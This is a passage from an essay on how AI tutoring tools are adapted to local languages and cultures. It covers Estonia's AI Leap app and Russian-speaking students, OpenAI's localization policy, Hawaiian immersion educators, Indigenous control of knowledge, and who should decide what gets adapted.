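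President Alar Karis initiated the program, which the education ministry and private backers fund equally. Researchers at the University of Tartu helped adapt the app and are studying its effects with Stanford University and OpenAI. The Estonian Language Institute provides text collections and has begun testing how well models handle Estonian language, culture and safety. Teachers and students share good practice and help develop ideas. Bardone and Forsler (2026), in *Education Futures in the Making*, studied the program's expert groups and concluded that the groups' design favored scientific, evidence-oriented expertise over other forms of knowledge. Such expertise is useful for finding out whether a hint helps students learn, but less suited to deciding whose history or language belongs in the app.

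Estonia's control over the underlying model is also limited. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* reports that the ministry negotiated with the French company Mistral, whose product wasn't ready. OpenAI and Google had to agree not to train their models on students' data and to store the data in approved locations. These terms protect students' privacy, but they don't determine the content of a model's answers to students about Estonia. The Estonian Human Development Report (2026) warns that dependence on large foreign companies can reduce the education system's autonomy.

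The foundation commissioned a study of such dangers from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, which finished it in June 2026. TI-Hüpe's *AI Leap Risk Assessment* summarizes the 12 risks the center identified. One is that the app may draw too little on Estonian teaching materials and local context, and so threaten the Estonian language and culture. Another is "value drift", in which a foreign company's app conveys values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. Both concern outside pressure on Estonia, and none of the 12 risks, as the foundation summarizes them, is specifically about students who speak another language at home.

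### Russian-speaking students

Roughly a quarter of Estonia's people speak Russian as their first language, and many of their children have attended Russian-language schools. In the fall of 2024, the country began moving these schools to teaching in Estonian, starting with grades 1 and 4. Interviewed in Õpetajate Leht's *Noor õpetaja Ida-Virumaal* (2026), a young teacher in Ida-Viru, a mostly Russian-speaking county in the northeast, supported the change but said that every subject lacked proper materials. *Digimängud I kooliastme muukeelsete õpilaste matemaatikaõppes*, a thesis on mathematics games, cites research that found 17 home languages other than Russian among students who don't speak Estonian at home.

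The best available figures on how Russian-speaking students use AI predate the app. In the fall of 2024, Tallinn University of Technology surveyed students in grades 4 to 9, and 6,796 answered in Estonian and 1,247 in Russian. According to Better Internet for Kids, the preliminary results showed that the Russian-speaking students used generative AI more. The suggested reason was that they had to write homework in Estonian and simple translation tools weren't good enough. If that is right, these students want help turning their Russian into Estonian, and an app that replies only in Estonian gives them only part of that help.

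The foundation's published figures on the app don't separate students by first language. By May 2026, it had invited 19,674 students, of whom 12,417 had opened an account and 5,705 were using the app in a given month, or 29 percent of those invited. In a spring survey of 182 students, overall satisfaction averaged 3.07, against a target of 4.2. One of the main complaints was that the app's default to Estonian caused confusion in foreign-language learning, where it is supposed to make an exception. Even if the survey had asked about home language, the sample was too small to show much about Russian speakers. If they made up a quarter of it, or about 45 students, any percentage calculated from their answers could be off by 15 points in either direction.

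There is a good case for the Estonian-only rule. Estonian has only about a million speakers, and students in Estonia need it for university and work. Karis told Euronews (2025) that without AI in Estonian, young people would "switch to English and we lose a lot". His argument is about the shift to English, but the rule also affects students whose other language is Russian. A student who can't follow a physics hint in Estonian may learn neither the physics nor the language. The student could ask ordinary ChatGPT in Russian, but would lose the app's guiding questions and the privacy terms that Estonia negotiated.

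The app could instead reply in Estonian and offer a Russian explanation on request, like the Hindi explanation for the student in Kakdwip. Schools could test whether this would weaken students' Estonian by offering the option to randomly chosen classes and comparing their physics and Estonian results with those of other classes after a year.

The children most affected by the change of school language can't use the app. Those who switched first are now in about the third and sixth grades. Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) reports that AI Leap expanded to younger grades in September, but only by training teachers. Visak acknowledged that younger students already use AI on a massive scale, presumably in versions that nobody has adapted for Estonian schools.

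### OpenAI's limits on localization

In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an education program whose first members include Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, the United Arab Emirates and Italy's conference of university rectors. The company offers to customize its tools for "local learning priorities". Because it works with governments and groups of universities, they will probably decide what those priorities are.

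The following month, OpenAI published its policy on localization. The policy allows adaptation to change a model's language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to omit something, the company must tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. It must also identify anything it adds. Separately, OpenAI prohibits the use of its models anywhere for persecution, mass surveillance, or the exclusion or manipulation of people on a large scale.

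Suppose a country bans criticism of a former ruler, and a student there asks about the ruler's reign. OpenAI would have to include a notice in the answer that the law had required it to remove criticism. The student still wouldn't get the criticism but would know to look for it elsewhere, which is better than silent censorship.

The policy is weaker against omissions that no law requires. A national curriculum might cover a war in detail but leave out the government's expulsion of a minority afterward. A model that followed this curriculum would not break any disclosure rule, because nobody had ordered it to remove anything. The rule about balance should prevent the omission, but OpenAI doesn't specify what standard to judge balance against. If the standard is ordinary ChatGPT's answer, the rule also preserves any slant in that answer. OpenAI also wants localized AI to reflect "cultural norms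 and values", which is hard to do through language and tone alone.

It is also unclear which products the promises cover. The red lines apply everywhere, but the commitments on facts and disclosure apply to products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers. A school app that a national foundation commissions might not be covered, even though OpenAI mentions the Estonian pilot in the same document. A ministry that wants these protections should write them into its contract.

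### What Hawaiian educators wanted

Communities, as well as national governments, might want to adapt an AI system. Mhasakar, Baker-Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Never Trust Anything Western*, surveyed 15 educators in Hawaii and interviewed four. All worked at public schools with Kaiapuni programs, which teach mainly in Hawaiian, a language that authorities once outlawed in schools. The study was about computer science, which Hawaii's schools had to start teaching in 2025. Fourteen of the 15 educators said it was very or extremely challenging to find culturally relevant materials for the subject in Hawaiian.

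Twelve of the 15 teachers said they would use an AI tool designed for Hawaiian immersion, and the other three were unsure, although the paper's title suggests that they rejected AI. They mostly wanted to save time. One teacher had spent about six weeks with colleagues building lessons that included Hawaiian language and culture. Others suggested using AI to illustrate children's books, turn research papers into presentations, or give teachers cultural background without adding to the work of Hawaiian colleagues.

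They mainly distrusted where the information came from. One teacher pointed out that many of the books behind AI models come from the American mainland, and said ChatGPT had described colonization in a "positive light". Another had to push the AI to use Hawaiian terms and got phrases such as "in the lush tropical paradise of Hawai'i". A third got better results by asking for answers "from an Indigenous Hawaiian epistemology" (a Hawaiian way of knowing). She thought it odd that anyone would assume she wanted the Hawaiian language with a Western perspective. A survey respondent worried that AI would misinterpret Hawaiian culture and then become "some kind of authority over it".

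These educators wanted a tool that would identify its sources, show whether Hawaiians had made and owned them, and admit when it didn't know something instead of making up an answer. A librarian also wanted it to credit stories in the Hawaiian way. Western catalogs usually credit whoever wrote a story down, whereas Hawaiian accounts also include where it came from and who passed it on.

Mhasakar and colleagues recommend organizing the material by place, because "Hawaiian" can be too broad a category. One teacher on Maui knows stories from across the islands, but his students respond best to those from the school's own town. He learns these from his wife, who grew up there. The community members who tell stories on field trips are sometimes students' uncles or aunts.

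The study is small, and some of the participants weren't Native Hawaiian, including the teacher who objected to ChatGPT's account of colonization. The researchers didn't interview elders or students as separate groups. Teachers who want a tool can't give permission on behalf of everyone whose stories it would use. Much of this knowledge exists mainly in speech, so building the tool could require people to record stories they have so far told only in person.

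### Why a community might keep knowledge out of a model

*Generative AI in the classroom risks further threatening Indigenous inclusion in schools* (Worrell, 2024) warns that Australian teachers who struggle with Indigenous content may turn to AI for help and spread false information instead of engaging with Indigenous knowledge. To show how easy it is to imitate Indigenous art, Worrell includes a picture in an "Indigenous" style, made by typing a few words into the image generator Midjourney. Such images can reduce Indigenous artists' incomes. During Australia's 2023 referendum on an Indigenous advisory body, people posted fake AI images of Indigenous "no" voters.

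A community can have good reasons to refuse to supply training data, even if the data might make a model more responsive to its culture. It may restrict who can hear a story as well as who can tell it. A storyteller can leave parts out depending on who is listening, but a model trained on the story can repeat it to anyone.

Training also makes it difficult to withdraw a story later. It adjusts a very large number of values inside the model, and no single value contains the story, so a developer can't simply delete it. The model may also mix the story with other versions and lose the names of the people who passed it on. Even an accurate copy could do harm if students began asking the software instead of their grandparents.

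A community could instead keep its stories in its own archive and let the software look them up when someone asks. The archive could check permission and name the source, and the community could withdraw a story later. This would provide much of what the Hawaiian educators wanted. But the text would still pass through the AI company's system, and a user could copy it, so the most restricted knowledge should stay out of the archive too.

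If a community refuses to contribute, a model may still answer from what outsiders have published, such as a missionary's diary or a tourist brochure, and students may see only those descriptions. The community could ask developers to have the model decline certain questions and direct students to a person or local organization, but that works only if the developers cooperate and the person or organization has time to answer. Worrell wants Indigenous people involved in AI at every stage, from development to use.

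### Mirrors and windows

A community with local control still has to decide how much of a child's education should be local. Rudine Sims Bishop, an American scholar of children's literature, compared books to mirrors, in which readers see lives like their own, and windows, through which they see other people's. Worrell quotes Bishop's warning that children who find no reflection of themselves, or only distorted ones, learn "a powerful lesson about how they are devalued". Bishop also worried that children from dominant groups who see only mirrors may get an exaggerated idea of their own importance.

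The boat problem reflects the lives of many children in Kakdwip. But if the tutor set every problem on a boat for a year, the children would get little practice with the train timetables and bank loans they might meet in an exam or a job in Kolkata. Adaptation can limit students like this while appearing to respect them. The risk is greater if the developers judge the tutor by how long children keep working, because familiar subjects may keep them working longer.

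An unfamiliar subject may need explaining before it works as a window into other people's lives. If nobody explains what a bake sale is, the brownies only make the problem harder to understand. The tutor could explain that American schools raise money this way and ask how it compares with the local school fair. The problem about tea pickers' pay is also a good window, because the pickers live in the same state as the student but earn their living very differently.

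The same lesson can be a mirror for one student, reflecting their own life, and a window for another, showing them an unfamiliar one. Many students in Tallinn know an Estonian folk tale from childhood, but it may be new to a refugee from Ukraine. A national system can easily give the majority mostly mirrors and everyone else mostly windows. A school would have to ask students which examples they recognized to find out whether this was happening, because it couldn't tell from a list of the topics covered.

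### Disputed history and an eclipse

Bishop's distinction is harder to apply when people disagree about what happened. Soviet forces drove the German army out of Estonia in 1944, and Soviet rule lasted until 1991. Estonian schools teach this period as an occupation. Some Russian-speaking families remember 1944 mainly as a victory over the Nazis, in which a grandparent may have fought. Õpetajate Leht asked the teacher in Ida-Viru whether the history students learned at school matched what they brought from home. Russian-speaking students raise such subjects themselves. At seminars held in 2024, one of students' seven main topics was geopolitics, and another was language and relations between ethnic groups (RJTK, 2025).

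A mirror here would be a chance for the student to discuss her family's memory, without the tutor claiming that Estonia joined the Soviet Union voluntarily or leaving out the deportation of more than 20,000 people in March 1949. The tutor can tell her that the Red Army defeated the Nazis in Estonia and that an occupation followed, because both are true. Her Estonian-speaking classmates should get the same facts, along with an explanation of why her family remembers the year differently, which would be a window for them.

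Students may hesitate to ask such questions in class. Thian reports that Estonian law treats their chats with AI as private correspondence, which teachers can't read without consent. This protects a student with an unpopular view, but it also prevents teachers from noticing a slanted answer. Teachers may also have prejudices. In Õpetajate Leht's *Siis, kui ma lõimisin ajalugu eesti keelega* (2026), a history teacher who had moved to a formerly Russian-language school recalled first asking a former colleague whether Putin's picture hung on the wall, which it didn't.

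The Hawaiian complaint was about ChatGPT's usual answer. If that answer praises the people who colonized Hawaii and omits their part in overthrowing the kingdom in 1893, it misleads a student in Ohio as much as one in Honolulu. A Hawaiian version would correct it only for the students most likely to hear the true story elsewhere. OpenAI should change the answer for everyone. Its rule against changing the balance of facts in one place makes sense only if the general answer is sound.

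Science can also conflict with local belief. Suppose a girl in Kakdwip says her grandmother throws away food cooked before an eclipse because the eclipse has spoiled it, a belief found in many parts of India. The tutor can ask about the custom without mocking it, and doesn't have to tell the family to stop. But it should say clearly that an eclipse doesn't spoil food, and explain that a solar eclipse is the moon's shadow falling on the earth. If it avoided the subject out of respect, she would learn less science than a child elsewhere.

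The girl's family is wrong about one thing, but their local knowledge can also help the tutor explain the astronomy. Fishing families know that the highest tides come around the new moon and the full moon. The tutor could ask where the sun, moon and earth must be at those times, and then why a solar eclipse happens only at a new moon.

### Who decides, and whom they can leave out

Each of the people or bodies that might control an adaptation has useful knowledge, and each can leave someone out.

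| Who decides | What they are well placed to decide | Whom they can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry | The curriculum, privacy terms and minimum standards for all schools | Minorities, migrants and people who dispute the official account |
| Community | Whether and how others may use its stories and knowledge | Members who disagree with its representatives, and classmates from elsewhere |
| Teacher | What suits a particular class | Students whose lives the teacher doesn't know |
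| Student | Personal interests and the language of an explanation | Students who are too young or unsure to choose well |

Ministry control has the widest reach. Estonia offered the app to nearly every upper secondary school from the start so that access wouldn't depend on where a student studied. Use still varied greatly. A participant in the program's student branch, who interviewed 22 students and 11 teachers at five schools, wrote in Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026) that people at some schools didn't know how to create an account. Even when a ministry provides the same tool to everyone, much of what students get from it depends on their teachers.

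Community control protects people whom a ministry might overrule, but someone has to speak for the community. In Kakdwip, the boat owners could easily take that role, since they have more money and free time than their crews. They might approve the problem that teaches the usual division of the catch and reject the one about whether that division is fair. Communities can also silence members who have left the religion or want to marry outside the group. Consultation should therefore include people without formal positions and let them object in private.

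Teachers can correct local mistakes that people in a capital city would probably miss. But a teacher who has just moved to a fishing town may know less about it than the children do, and a class whose teacher dislikes AI may get no adaptation. Letting students choose would help the girl who is tired of boats and the Russian speaker who wants one difficult sentence explained in Russian. It works less well for providing windows onto other lives, because students can't ask for subjects they have never heard of, and some would choose the same subject, such as cricket, every time.

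Different groups could decide how the system adapts. A ministry could set the facts and skills that every student should learn, and communities could control their own restricted knowledge. Within those limits, teachers could choose examples, and students could choose the language of explanations and turn down a personal example. An independent tester would need to try the system with questions from minority students, since a complaint procedure in Estonian would not reach many of the people it was meant for.

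Some decisions would still belong to more than one of these groups. If elders withdrew a story that a teacher had used for years, the elders should normally get their way, because they can't take the story back from a model and the teacher can use a different one. A parent who wanted the tutor to skip eclipses would have a weaker claim. The family could keep its custom even if the tutor covered eclipses, and the child would have no other way to learn the science at school.
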